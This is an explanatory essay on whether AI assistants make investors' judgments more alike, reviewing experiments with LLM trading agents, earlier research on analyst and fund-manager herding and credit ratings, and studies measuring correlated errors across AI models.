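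The agents' explanations also suggest that they often avoided herding by ignoring other traders, which meant losing useful evidence. In one session, after a run of sales had lowered the price to 15.52, an agent chose to buy even on a blue signal, reasoning that such a signal made the asset worth 30 on average. That estimate left out the information from other traders already reflected in the price. With that information included, the asset was worth about 7. Hansen and Lee had Claude 3.7 classify all the explanations, and in 63% of them the agent had calculated the value from its own signal alone.

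To see whether guidance would change this, Hansen and Lee created what they call optimal agents. They describe these agents as guided to maximise profit, but whenever theory favoured copying, they also told the agents in the prompt that following the herd was optimal. With the slow price, the guided agents herded in 47% of decisions, and their expected profit was about 15 units of the experimental currency per decision, against 3.8 for the unguided agents. The herding rate varied by model, with Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 herding in 75% of decisions and Nova Pro in none.

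Agents instructed to act as professional traders who maximise their firm's profits behaved much like agents without those instructions. A brokerage that tunes its assistant for returns would therefore bring herding back only if the tuning taught the model to learn from other people's trades.

Such learning would have benefits as well as costs. Hansen and Lee simulated markets of 100 rounds in which traders behaved as they had in the laboratory. With unguided AI agents, the price soon approached the true value, even when half the traders were human. With guided agents and a price that adjusted slowly, the typical market approached the true value even faster, but a few ended almost 100 points away from it because early wrong signals set off a cascade. The unguided result fits simulations by Ross and colleagues, in which more AI trading brought prices closer to true value as long as nobody fed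 the traders false commentary.

### Why agents that never copy can still err together

None of these results measures correlated judgment, because an average over four models shows how often agents made a particular choice but not whether they made it at the same time.

One of Hansen and Lee's tests illustrates the problem. They changed the colours of the signals so that red meant good news and green meant bad. With the slow price, the agents then traded the wrong way in 25% of decisions on average, but this was because Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong while the other three models made no errors of this kind. If every investor in a market erred independently a quarter of the time, most of the mistakes would cancel out. But investors who all relied on Claude 3.5 would have bought on bad news together, even without copying each other. The newer Claude 3.7 coped with the reversed colours,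 so this particular flaw may already be fixed.

A milder case occurred in one round of the main experiment, when all the Claude 3.5 agents declined to trade on a blue signal with the price at 30. Each had calculated that the asset was worth exactly 30. They acted alike because they had done the same calculation and left out the same evidence, not because they were herding.

The design also gave each trader a separate signal, whereas investors who ask the same chatbot partly share theirs. Hansen and Lee acknowledge in the revised paper that if investors use AI to interpret information, their signals may become more alike and markets more correlated.

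In the start-up example, imitation led the crowd to the wrong choice in about 16% of cases. Suppose the investors instead ignore one another and all follow one assistant, which is right 70% of the time, as each investor's own research was. They no longer copy one another, but they are all wrong together in 30% of cases. The assistant would have to be right about 84% of the time to match the results of imitation. An assistant that was right 95% of the time would do much better, even though the investors would still always agree.

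### Whether prices absorb news faster

Evidence from real share prices bears on whether AI assistants improve prices. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, asked GPT-4 whether about 159,000 headlines about 4,123 American companies were good or bad for their share prices. The headlines dated from October 2021 to May 2024, after the model's training data ended.

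One headline reported that the insurer Cigna had dropped its pursuit of Humana, a rival. A commercial sentiment tool scored this as good news for Humana. GPT-4 classed it as bad news, because Humana's shareholders could no longer expect a buyer to pay a premium for their shares. An investor with little experience of takeovers could easily make the same mistake as the tool, and an assistant might correct it.

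Lopez-Lira and Tang then built a portfolio that bought companies with good headlines and sold short those with bad ones. The portfolio gained from the immediate price reaction to overnight news on 93% of days. Ordinary investors could not have earned this return, since prices had already jumped by the time the market opened. But prices kept drifting in the same direction for a day or two, evidently because other investors were slow to work out what the headlines meant. On the first day, this drift earned the portfolio an average of 0.34% before trading costs, about three quarters of it from bad news.

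Trading on the drift became less profitable over time. The strategy's Sharpe ratio, its average return relative to how much returns fluctuate, fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang explain this with a model in which the price is a weighted average of investors' assessments. When inattentive investors adopt a capable language model, their assessments improve, so the price moves further at once and less drift remains to exploit.

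They call this evidence suggestive, and the timing fits their explanation poorly. The largest drop came between 2021 and 2022, but ChatGPT was not released until November 2022, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023. The very high starting figure covers a single quarter, and market conditions changed a lot in those years. Studies of trading during ChatGPT outages can link price changes to AI use more directly.

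A shared mistake could also make the returns fall. The strategy profits from the gap between GPT-4's assessment and the current price, and investors who trade on that assessment close the gap whether or not the assessment is correct. But if users were pushing prices too far, the later reversals should make the strategy lose money. It still made money in early 2024, which is only weak evidence against overreaction because a Sharpe ratio of 1.22 over five months is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

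AI may also make prices better in one respect and worse in another. Huang and You (2026) found that mutual funds that adopt AI gather more information about companies' short-term fundamentals and less about their long-term ones. Share prices then reflect near-term earnings better, but they become less informative about the long term and less useful to companies deciding what to invest in. The retailer's share price might reflect next quarter's sales more accurately but be a poorer guide to whether it should build new shops.

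### When AI traders follow the trend

Bubbles formed in two 2026 experiments in which AI traders could influence one another over many rounds of trading.

Ouyang and Sui (2026) tested 14 models in *Dissecting AI Trading*. In the basic set-up, 20 copies of one model traded a share for 20 rounds. The share's fundamental value stayed at 14, and the agents had the information to work this out, but they based their forecasts heavily on recent returns. They also showed the disposition effect, a tendency seen in human investors to sell shares that have gained and keep those that have lost. The agents' trades closely followed their forecasts, whereas human investors often fail to act on theirs. During bubbles, the agents' written plans referred to chasing momentum and riding the bubble.

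Prompts that discouraged these habits shrank the bubbles, and prompts that encouraged them made the bubbles larger. Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could use this sensitivity to stabilise markets. It could also do harm, because a company that changes a popular assistant's default instructions changes them for all its users at once.

The market in *Machine Spirits*, by Saxena and colleagues, makes it easier to see why following a trend can pay. Six agents repeatedly forecast the price of an asset with a fundamental value of 60, and their forecasts determine the price:

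price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05,

where 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If all six keep forecasting 60, the price is 60. If all six keep forecasting 70, the price is 69.5, and everyone earns nearly the full reward for accuracy although the asset is overpriced. An agent that held out for 60 while the other five forecast 70 would miss by about 8 and earn nothing, because the reward falls to zero once the error exceeds 7.

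Of the 15 models, o3, o3-mini, OLMO-Think and Qwen3-14B produced a bubble every time, and Qwen3-32B did so in 40% of runs. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash kept the price at or very near 60. The other seven avoided bubbles, but most of their forecasts were biased. More reasoning did not always help. Qwen3-14B stopped producing bubbles when the researchers switched off its reasoning. They suspect that bubbles require a model capable enough to extrapolate a trend but not to settle on the fundamental value.

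People had done worse than most of the models. In the original 2008 version of this experiment, human groups produced bubbles in five of six markets. The three steadiest models may have had an advantage, since all three showed some sign of knowing about the original experiment from their training data, but o3 also recognised it and still produced bubbles.

Even the steady models became less steady when they traded with a different model. Saxena and colleagues placed either GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 3 Flash in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Each began by forecasting 60, earned little and switched to following the trend. Gemini 3 Flash based its forecasts on what the others were likely to predict. It earned more than they did, and the bubbles became shorter and sharper. GPT-5 Mini switched more cautiously, which slowed the bubbles.

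The researchers also ran 50 markets that each mixed six different models. Only two of the six produced bubbles when trading with copies of themselves, yet about half of the mixed markets had one. The models' errors also partly overlapped. The squared error of the average forecast, which does not come from disagreement among the agents, made up 41% of the typical agent's squared error. Using different models did not make the forecasts independent, because they were all based on the same market price.

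These markets are very small and have no short sellers, and no news ever arrives to bring prices back to realistic levels. They still show a limit of the Federal Reserve experiment. In that experiment, each agent traded once and earned money according to what the asset was worth, so other traders' opinions mattered only as evidence of its value. In the market of Saxena and colleagues, agents earned money by predicting a price that other agents' opinions determined, and ignoring those opinions was a losing strategy.

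Real investors face both situations. Someone who buys the retailer's shares to collect dividends for twenty years can ignore the crowd, and an assistant that values the business well may help her do so. Someone who plans to sell next month needs to know what others will pay then, and a good assistant will help him anticipate the crowd and join it early. Venture investors often face the second situation, even though they hold their shares for years, because a start-up that needs more money depends on what the next investors think of it.

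## The case that investors converged long before AI: analysts, credit ratings and careers

Professional investors also care about other people's opinions because clients and employers compare them with their rivals. According to the third view of AI and herding, such pressures had made investors' judgments alike decades before ChatGPT. If so, an AI assistant is only the newest source investors share, and it sometimes just passes on price targets from analysts, an older one.

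AI will change little only if investors' errors were already highly correlated and assistants add few new ones. Economists have studied the earlier correlation since the 1990s and disagree about how much of it comes from imitation.

### Why a manager prefers to be wrong in company

In an information cascade, people copy others because those others may know something. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argued in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that a manager may also copy a rival to protect her reputation, even if she has to ignore good information of her own.

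*Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) sets out a simplified version of their model that is easy to work through with numbers. Two fund managers, Ana and Ben, decide in turn whether to buy the retailer's shares, which are equally likely to do well or badly. Half of all managers are skilled, but nobody knows which half, including the managers themselves. Suppose a skilled manager's research is right 80% of the time and an unskilled manager's is right half the time. Two skilled managers always reach the same finding, because they see the same evidence. In every other pairing, the managers' mistakes are independent.

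Employers later see what each manager did and how the shares performed. If both managers followed their own research, Ben's employer would put these probabilities on his being skilled, starting from 50%:

| Ben's decision | Turns out right | Turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as Ana's | 65% | 46% |
| Different from Ana's | 53% | 13% |

Ben's reputation suffers little if he and Ana are both wrong, because the same unlucky finding can mislead two skilled managers. It suffers badly if he alone is wrong. Even when he is right, his reputation gains less if Ana is wrong than if she is right too.

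Now suppose Ana has bought the shares and Ben's research is unfavourable. The two findings cancel out, so the shares still have an even chance of doing well. If Ben stays out, his expected reputation is 33%, the average of 53% and 13%. If he buys, and his employer takes this as his honest opinion, it is about 56%, so he buys. An employer who understands his motive will learn nothing from the purchase and leave his reputation at 50%, but that is better than 33%. Managers who decide after Ben face the same choice, so a hundred of them may hold the shares based on Ana's research alone.

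Scharfstein and Stein thought that this required skilled managers' errors to be correlated. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also called *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that it usually does not, although correlation strengthens the incentive to herd. The requirement holds in the example only because the shares start with even chances. With a 60% starting chance of doing well and all errors independent, Ben's expected reputation is 48% if he copies Ana's purchase and 42% if he follows his own unfavourable research.

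Managers can converge without watching one another. Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein (2005), in *Anchoring Near the Lighthouse*, proposed that forecasters who fear for their reputations can end up with similar forecasts because each stays close to the same external signal. They developed the idea for bond market analysts, but a widely used AI assistant could serve as such a signal too.

Assistants could strengthen or weaken the motive to herd, depending on who benefits from them. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* presents a newer model in which experts are more likely to herd when their information is highly correlated, which suggests that a shared assistant would increase herding. But agreeing with Ana protects Ben only because it is a sign of skill. If skilled and unskilled managers all get the same answer from the same chatbot, agreement is little evidence of his ability, and that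 part of his incentive to herd weakens.

Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) point out in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* that the model also assumes everyone can invest at the same price, and that it is unclear how far moving prices would reduce the waste. This is an important limitation for listed shares. The fixed price suits private deals better, and venture investors have career worries too.

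### How alike fund managers' trades were

If careers pushed managers together strongly, their trades should show it. The usual measure compares the share of funds buying a stock in a quarter with the share expected if the funds had decided independently. Bikhchandani and Sharma report an excess of 2.7 percentage points among 341 managers of American pension money in the late 1980s, 2.5 points among 274 mutual funds over the decade to 1984, and 3.4 points among nearly all mutual funds between 1975 and 1994. An excess of 2.5 points means that when 100 funds trade a stock, two or three more of them are on the same side than would be expected if they had decided independently.

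That excess is small, and the researchers who studied the pension funds concluded that the managers did not herd significantly. But if buying and selling are equally likely, an excess of 2.5 points among 100 funds corresponds to a correlation of about 0.017 between any two funds' trades. With that correlation, the 100 funds trade like roughly 38 independent ones.

The measure could understate similar trading because it ignores how much each fund trades and groups together funds with different aims. It also counts similar trading from any cause, including news that everyone has read. Bikhchandani and Sharma argue that funds rarely see one another's trades in a single stock soon enough to copy them, so much of the excess probably reflects shared information.

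Later returns help somewhat to distinguish the causes. From 1975 to 1994, the stocks that mutual funds bought together outperformed the stocks they sold together over the next six months, which fits shared insight. *Analyst Recommendations, Mutual Fund Herding, and Overreaction in Stock Prices* finds that funds buy together after analysts as a group upgrade a stock and sell together after downgrades. The response is stronger for downgrades and among managers with more to fear for their careers. Between 1994 and 2006, however, stocks that funds sold together in this way first did badly and then recovered, which suggests that a shared source and a career motive together produced shared error. The version of the paper covering those years calls this the first evidence that institutional trading destabilises American share prices.

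### Do analysts herd?

The funds were following analysts, so it matters whether the analysts had reached their opinions separately. Welch (2000), in *Herding among security analysts*, examined how one analyst's buy or sell recommendation affects later ones. Each revision influenced the next two analysts, apparently because it contained fresh information. Analysts also moved towards the prevailing consensus, but no more strongly when it later proved right than when it proved wrong. If they had followed the consensus because it was informative, they should have followed it more closely when it was right. The consensus also had more influence in favourable markets, so rising markets could rest on less information than the number of optimistic analysts suggests.

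However, Welch could not see what information the analysts had received, so he could not tell whether they were imitating one another or reacting to the same news.

Evidence about careers makes imitation more plausible. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose them over bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the consensus, even among analysts of similar accuracy. As one would expect, inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus. Career incentives may also bias a whole profession in the same direction without any imitation. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that among equally accurate analysts, the more optimistic ones made better career moves.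 For companies whose shares the analyst's own bank had helped to sell, accuracy mattered less and optimism mattered more.

Jegadeesh and Kim (2007), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, tried to isolate imitation by looking at how share prices react to rating changes. If most analysts rate a retailer "hold", an analyst who dislikes standing out will move to "sell" only on strong evidence, but will move from "buy" to "hold" on little. Investors who know this should react more to the downgrade to "sell". If analysts care only about their evidence, distance from the consensus should not affect the reaction. If they like to stand out, investors should discount rating changes that move away from the consensus.

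The published version of the study covers 71,555 upgrades and downgrades of 5,714 companies between 1993 and 2005, according to Emory Business' *Analysts might herd but don't trample investors* (2011). Downgrades that moved away from the consensus lowered the share price by 4% that day relative to the market, compared with 2.4% for downgrades towards it. Upgrades away from the consensus raised the price by 2.15%, compared with 1.75% for upgrades towards it. Analysts at large brokerages seemed to herd more. Analysts in general herded less after a 2002 legal settlement separated research from investment banking at ten big firms, which suggests that their employers' incentives had contributed to the herding.

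Prices did not reverse over the following six months, so Jegadeesh and Kim doubt that analysts' herding destabilises the market. Investors appear to allow for the herding. The evidence on mutual funds seems to conflict with this, but both findings can be true. The average reaction to one analyst's revision may be about right, while the price overshoots when career-minded funds all respond to a change in the consensus.

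One weakness of the test is that an analyst who moves towards the consensus may simply be late in learning what others already know. Her revision should then move prices less, even if she has no wish to conform. Jegadeesh and Kim got much the same result when they excluded revisions made within five days of another analyst's, but that doesn't rule out analysts who were more than five days late.

In *Who herds?* (2006), Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati reached the opposite conclusion about earnings forecasts. Suppose the consensus is that the retailer will earn $2.00 a share and one analyst forecasts $2.20. If that is her honest middle estimate, actual earnings should come in above $2.20 about as often as below. If she really expected $2.30 and shaded her forecast towards the crowd, earnings should beat $2.20 more than half the time. They found that such forecasts tend to overshoot instead,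 as if she had expected $2.10 and exaggerated her difference from the consensus, a pattern they call anti-herding. Their test allows for information that analysts share, industry-wide surprises, and a general tendency towards optimism.

Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, likewise found that analysts give their private information too much weight, particularly when it makes them more favourable than the consensus. Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann also found anti-herding outside the stock market, in forecasts of new housing construction, and forecasters in Canada and the United States were less accurate when they anti-herded more. The dispute continues, however. *Do financial analysts herd?* examines whether forecasts draw closer together as more analysts cover a company, and reports strong evidence of an incentive to herd.

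Part of the conflict may come from what each study measured. A company's next results show within months whether an earnings forecast was right, so a bold analyst who is right gets credit quickly. It is harder to tell whether a "hold" rating was right, and following the crowd is a safer way to avoid blame. Jegadeesh and Kim also note that early studies that found herding in earnings forecasts did not properly separate it from shared information, while several later studies that did found anti-herding. Much of the old similarity between analysts' forecasts probably came from reading the same accounts and hearing the same managers.

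That supports the view that shared sources are nothing new, but it weakens the claim that careers always push people toward the same view, since some careers reward standing out. Real variety also seems useful. Drake, Moon and Warren, in *Classifying Forecasts*, sorted analysts' revisions into five types, including "herder", "contrarian" and "independent", and found that the consensus was more accurate when it included a greater mix of types.

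### Measuring what analysts have in common

Analysts can exaggerate their differences and still share most of their errors. In *Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment*, Barron, Kim, Lim and Stevens (1998) devised a way to separate the errors analysts share from those specific to each analyst.

Treat each analyst's error as the sum of a common part, which is the same for everyone, and a private part. The common part moves all the forecasts together, so it does not affect how far apart they are. The dispersion D, which is the variance of the forecasts around their mean, therefore measures only the private part. Averaging N forecasts leaves the common part untouched and divides the variance of the private part by N. If C is the variance of the common part and SE is the squared error of the mean forecast, then on average

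SE = C + D/N.

This gives C = SE − D/N. The total variance of one analyst's error is C + D, and the error correlation is the common share of it:

ρ = (SE − D/N) / (SE + (1 − 1/N)D).

Suppose ten analysts cover the retailer, with dispersion D = 1 and squared error SE = 2. The common variance is 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 and the total variance is 2 + 0.9 = 2.9, so the correlation ρ between their errors is about 0.66. Together, the ten analysts provide about as much information as 1.5 independent ones. If their errors were independent, the squared error would be only 0.1 at the same dispersion.

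SE and D have to be averages over many forecasts, because in a single quarter the mean forecast may be exactly right by luck. The formula then gives a correlation of −0.11, which isn't evidence of how analysts work. A high ρ also doesn't prove that they used the same source. For example, if a warehouse burns down after everyone has published, all the forecasts will be too high.

Career incentives also distort the estimate, because the formula assumes that forecasts are honest. If the ten analysts had doubled their distance from the group's average to stand out, their honest dispersion would have been 0.25 instead of 1, and the correlation about 0.89 instead of 0.66. Such anti-herding makes analysts look more independent than they are, while herding makes them look less independent.

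The effect of AI assistants on a group's accuracy depends on how correlated its members' errors already are. If an assistant raises the correlation among ten analysts' errors from 0.66 to 0.80 and leaves each analyst's accuracy unchanged, the typical error of their average grows by about 9%. If the correlation rises by the same amount from 0.10 to 0.24, the error grows by about 29%. Analysts who already read the same filings and attend the same earnings calls therefore have less independence to lose than individuals who had been using different sources.

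### How credit ratings became a shared judgment

Credit ratings became widely used partly because regulators required them, whereas people read analysts' opinions by choice. A rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, given as a grade from AAA downwards. In 1936 American regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission began to base brokers' capital requirements on ratings from agencies it recognised, and later rules for money market funds and insurers used ratings too. The international Basel II rules of 2004 let banks use ratings to work out how much capital to hold.

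Private contracts did the same. Pension funds told their managers to hold only bonds above a certain grade, and lenders wrote clauses requiring collateral if a borrower's rating fell. When the agencies downgraded the insurer AIG on 15 September 2008, it owed its trading partners billions of dollars in extra collateral, and the Federal Reserve rescued it the next day.

Investors bound by such rules act on a rating whether or not they believe it. In the United States before the crisis, a bank had to hold capital of about 4% against ordinary home loans, but only 1.6% against an AAA security made from home loans. The lower requirement could make the security worth buying even if the bank's own staff thought the rating too generous.

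The rating agencies made the same mistake before 2008. They underestimated how often loans would default together, because their models relied heavily on years in which American house prices had not fallen nationwide. Suppose two loans each have a 10% chance of default, and a security pays in full if at least one is repaid. If the defaults are independent, the security fails 1% of the time. If their correlation is 0.44, it fails 5% of the time, by the same arithmetic that made two analysts wrong together five times as often as chance.

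Banks then repackaged securities from many such pools into new ones, which multiplied the mistake. Suppose a model gives each of two securities a 1% chance of failure and treats them as independent. A product that fails only if both do would then seem to have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. If each really has a 5% chance of failure, and both fail in the same housing slump, the product's true chance of failing is also 5%, or 500 times higher than the model's estimate. Banks could also run the agencies' published models and assemble pools that only just earned the grade they wanted, so the products on sale tended to be those whose risk the models understated most. The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

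The Financial Stability Board responded in 2010 with principles for reducing reliance on ratings. The Dodd-Frank Act of the same year required American regulators to remove references to ratings from their rules, and they largely did. The European Union passed a law in 2013 against relying on ratings mechanically.

Regulators found it harder to replace the rating agencies' judgment. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international bank rules, proposed to drop ratings from its standard method for corporate loans and use each company's revenue and debt instead. It restored ratings a year later after respondents objected, and now asks banks to check them with their own research. American insurance regulators stopped using ratings for mortgage securities but hired a single firm, PIMCO, to model losses on the residential ones, so every insurer came to depend on PIMCO's estimates. S&P, Moody's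 and Fitch still issue more than 90% of the ratings outstanding in the United States. The reform reduced legal reliance on ratings much more than it reduced the number of people who use them, because investors still want a cheap common measure of risk.

### What assistants have in common with ratings

AI assistants share the basic weakness of credit ratings, since a mistake at a few suppliers can affect thousands of decisions. But such a mistake would spread differently through AI assistants than through ratings.

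Borrowers have paid for most credit ratings since the 1970s, which gives agencies a reason to be generous to the companies they rate. Investors or their employers usually pay for an AI assistant, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, although the company being assessed still writes many of the pages the assistant retrieves. The assistant's supplier is instead tempted to please the user. An assistant that tells optimists to buy and pessimists to sell gives poor advice, but it would not make them agree.

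A credit rating is public and the same for everyone, so critics can challenge it and, after a few years, anyone can compare it with the record of defaults. This also makes it easy for nervous managers to rely on the same rating. An AI assistant's answers are private and vary with the question, so its users may differ more. But if the answers share a bias, outsiders have no published grade to examine, and a sceptical investor may not learn that there is a common mistake to bet against.

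No general rule requires investors to consult a chatbot or to sell when its opinion changes. This is probably the most important difference, because it leaves pass-through up to the investor. The difference could narrow without any new law if employers began to ask managers why they had ignored the firm's assistant. Ben would then have the same reason to follow the assistant that he had for following Ana.

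Users can also question an assistant. A small bondholder can read the agency's report but can't ask what would happen to the grade if house prices fell by 20%, whereas the retailer's prospective shareholder can ask her chatbot for the case against buying, or what would happen if sales fell by a tenth. This helps if the model has overlooked something that a direct question brings out, but much less if the fault is in the model's knowledge or the pages it retrieves.

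## How alike are the judgments of different AI models?

A chatbot's answer may depend on which company's model produced it. If models from rival developers misjudge the same businesses in the same direction, switching from ChatGPT to Claude gives an investor little protection. But competition among developers already limits the damage one model's flaw can do if the models make independent errors.

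Researchers have compared models on exam questions, résumés, share recommendations and news headlines. Their results range from near-total agreement to frequent disagreement, partly because they measured different things.

### Agreement on wrong answers

The largest comparison is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It uses 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford.

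To exclude agreement on right answers, the researchers counted how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. A Helm question has three wrong answers, so two models picking among them at random would match a third of the time, but the average pair matched 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine wrong answers, which makes chance matches rarer, but the average pair still matched 42% of the time.

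Some of the closest matches are easy to explain. Two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently built on the other, chose the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. But a Google model and one from Writer, a smaller company, did so on 99.87%, and the researchers knew of no public link between them. When both of those models were wrong, comparing their answers would almost never have alerted an investor to the error.

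Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate what makes a pair more alike.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, picking at random | 13% | 33% |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Extra if both models come from the same company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Extra if both have the same base architecture | 7.6 points | not tested |
| Extra if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

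Models from the same provider tend to be more alike, although the seven-model trading study by Ross and colleagues was too small to show this. On Helm, which includes the GPT and Claude families, accuracy has a larger effect than provider, so two accurate models from rival companies are more alike than two average models from the same company.

Random picking is a low standard, however. Exam writers make some wrong answers more tempting than others, so two students who had never met would often choose the same one. The measure also doesn't carry over directly to a choice between buying and selling. That choice has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always match. The relevant measure there is ρ, which measures whether the models are wrong about the same companies.

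Kim and colleagues tested something closer to an investor's task by having 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. They subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and treated the difference as the model's error. For models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65. That probably overstates how much error the models share, because the same human rating is used to calculate every model's error, so a mistake in it looks like a mistake by all the models. If the human's errors were as large as the models' and everyone erred independently, the calculated errors would still have a correlation of 0.5.

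The researchers also simulated 20 firms that used these models to choose whom to interview for the same job. Each firm picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. About 20% of applicants got no interview at any firm, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random and 75% if they had all used the same model. So most applicants got at least one interview even though the models' errors were substantially correlated, and some of those who got none may have been poor candidates.

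### What counts as independent

Measuring excess agreement requires an assumption about how much independent models would agree. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that the choice of assumption can determine the result. Garg and Raghavan had both contributed to the case for concern, Garg through the study by Kim and colleagues and Raghavan through the theorem about two hiring firms.

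Their main example is the difficulty of the questions. Suppose two assistants each answer 70% of questions about companies correctly. Half the questions are easy, such as whether the retailer has enough cash to pay this year's interest, and each assistant gets 90% of these right. The other half are hard, such as whether its new type of shop will make money, and each gets 50% right. On any given question, a mistake by one assistant doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely.

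Both assistants are wrong on 1% of the easy questions and 25% of the hard ones, which is 13% overall. Someone who knew only that each errs 30% of the time would expect both to be wrong on 9%. The error correlation comes out as

ρ = (0.13 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.19.

The formula for the effective number of judges would give at most about five, however many such assistants there were. But the correlation arises only because the calculation mixes easy and hard questions, not because any assistant has picked up a mistake from another or from a common source.

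On the hard questions, a hundred assistants of this kind would split about evenly, and their users' trades would roughly cancel out. But if the assistants had all learned the same false belief about the retailer, their users would trade in the same direction.

To allow for difficulty, Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It sets the probability that model j answers question i correctly at

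Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ),

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, aᵢ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the sum into a probability. Any correlation left after subtracting these probabilities from the actual results is excess correlation. When the researchers treated all questions as equally easy, models on both leaderboards looked strongly correlated, as in earlier work. Once they let difficulty vary, much of the excess disappeared, and some of the correlations became slightly negative.

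This does not prove that the models are independent, because the method infers difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model relies on the same false report about the retailer, they will all get the question wrong and the method will class it as hard. Jo and colleagues saw signs of this problem when they analysed OpenAI's models alone, which should have a lot in common but looked almost uncorrelated. The correlation appeared only as the researchers added other companies' models, whose different answers showed that some of the "hard" questions were hard mainly for OpenAI's. The researchers also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

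Jo and colleagues reach different conclusions about the two leaderboards. The Hugging Face models fell into two groups that roughly matched who had developed the models and how, rather than which subjects they were strong in. The researchers take this as evidence of some real monoculture. The Helm models varied too little to show whether they agreed because the questions were hard or because they shared flaws. That leaves the question open for many of the commercial models that investors use.

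### Three models and 24 stocks

*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) gives the highest estimate from investing. Zhang collected daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly in technology, between 17 February and 24 November 2026. A Buy counted as correct if the price rose over roughly the next month of trading, and a Sell if it fell.

In 189 cases, all three models gave a Buy or a Sell on the same stock on the same day. The calls were unanimous Buys in 97.0% of these cases when the Nasdaq-100 index had not fallen over the previous month, and in 95.6% when it had. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three were equivalent to about 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time. The majority of three independent voters with the same average accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time.

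These figures are weaker evidence of similar reasoning than they seem. If three models always choose Buy, they are all right when the share price rises and all wrong when it falls, so their error correlation is 1 no matter how differently they reasoned.

A slightly weaker lean towards Buy has nearly the same effect. Suppose 60% of shares rise, and three assistants choose at random, independently of one another, but pick Buy 98% of the time. Each assistant is wrong in 40.4% of cases, almost always because it chose Buy and the share fell. Any two are wrong together in 38.4% of cases, compared with 16.3% if their errors were independent. This gives an error correlation of 0.92, and all three choose Buy together 94% of the time. A lean towards Buy could therefore produce most of Zhang's result even if the models had no analysis in common.

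Zhang also reports Cohen's kappa, which allows for this by subtracting the agreement expected from how often each model chooses Buy. Kappa would be 0 for the random assistants and 1 for perfect agreement. It averaged 0.64 for the real models, so their rare Sells coincided more often than chance would explain. But this evidence is thin, because only six of the 161 joint calls with a known outcome and market condition included any Sell.

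The 1.03 figure is still useful to an investor who wants to know how much a second and third opinion add. Three Buy ratings from these models gave her hardly more information than one. The figure is much weaker evidence that the models misread the same balance sheets.

Rising prices also made the models' lean toward Buy look better. Across all stocks and days, prices rose over the following month 53% of the time in calm markets and 62% after a fall, so choosing Buy by habit would have been right more often than not. Claude and Gemini did slightly worse than the calm-market rate, at 48% and 50%. The record includes only one sell-off, in October and November 2026, and calls from its final weeks have no outcome yet. Data from more falling markets would show whether the models keep choosing Buy together when doing so loses money.

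The sample also limits the evidence because it has only 24 stocks, mostly in technology, which tend to rise and fall together. Calls made on successive days are also judged over one-month periods that overlap almost completely. One turn in the sector can therefore make dozens of calls right or wrong at once, so the 177 joint calls with known outcomes provide far less evidence than 177 independent tests would. The models might also have disagreed more about banks or retailers. Zhang, who chose the stocks, made 833 calls on them, and 830 were Buys. That is an even stronger lean towards Buy than the models showed, so part of their lean may come from the choice of stocks.

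Joint calls also leave out much of the disagreement. Zhang counts a Hold as no call, so the 97% figure excludes any day when Claude gave a Buy, DeepSeek a Sell and Gemini a Hold. Sells made up 27.5% of all DeepSeek's calls, compared with 1.8% of Claude's and 8.5% of Gemini's. At most six of the 161 joint calls can have included a Sell from DeepSeek, so most of its 205 Sells must have come when at least one of the other models gave neither a Buy nor a Sell. DeepSeek was also the only one of the three whose share of Buys fell far during the year, mainly in the last months as the market dropped.

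### What chatbots put in a portfolio

The models also lean the same way when they can choose from the whole market. For *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) collected stock recommendations every day, which avoided the risk that a model's training data already showed how the stocks would perform. According to Altiorem's summary of the paper, the data begin in August 2025 and cover two versions of ChatGPT and one each of Claude, Gemini and Grok. Some prompts asked for a portfolio that would beat a market index over a year, and others asked the model to manage an existing portfolio.

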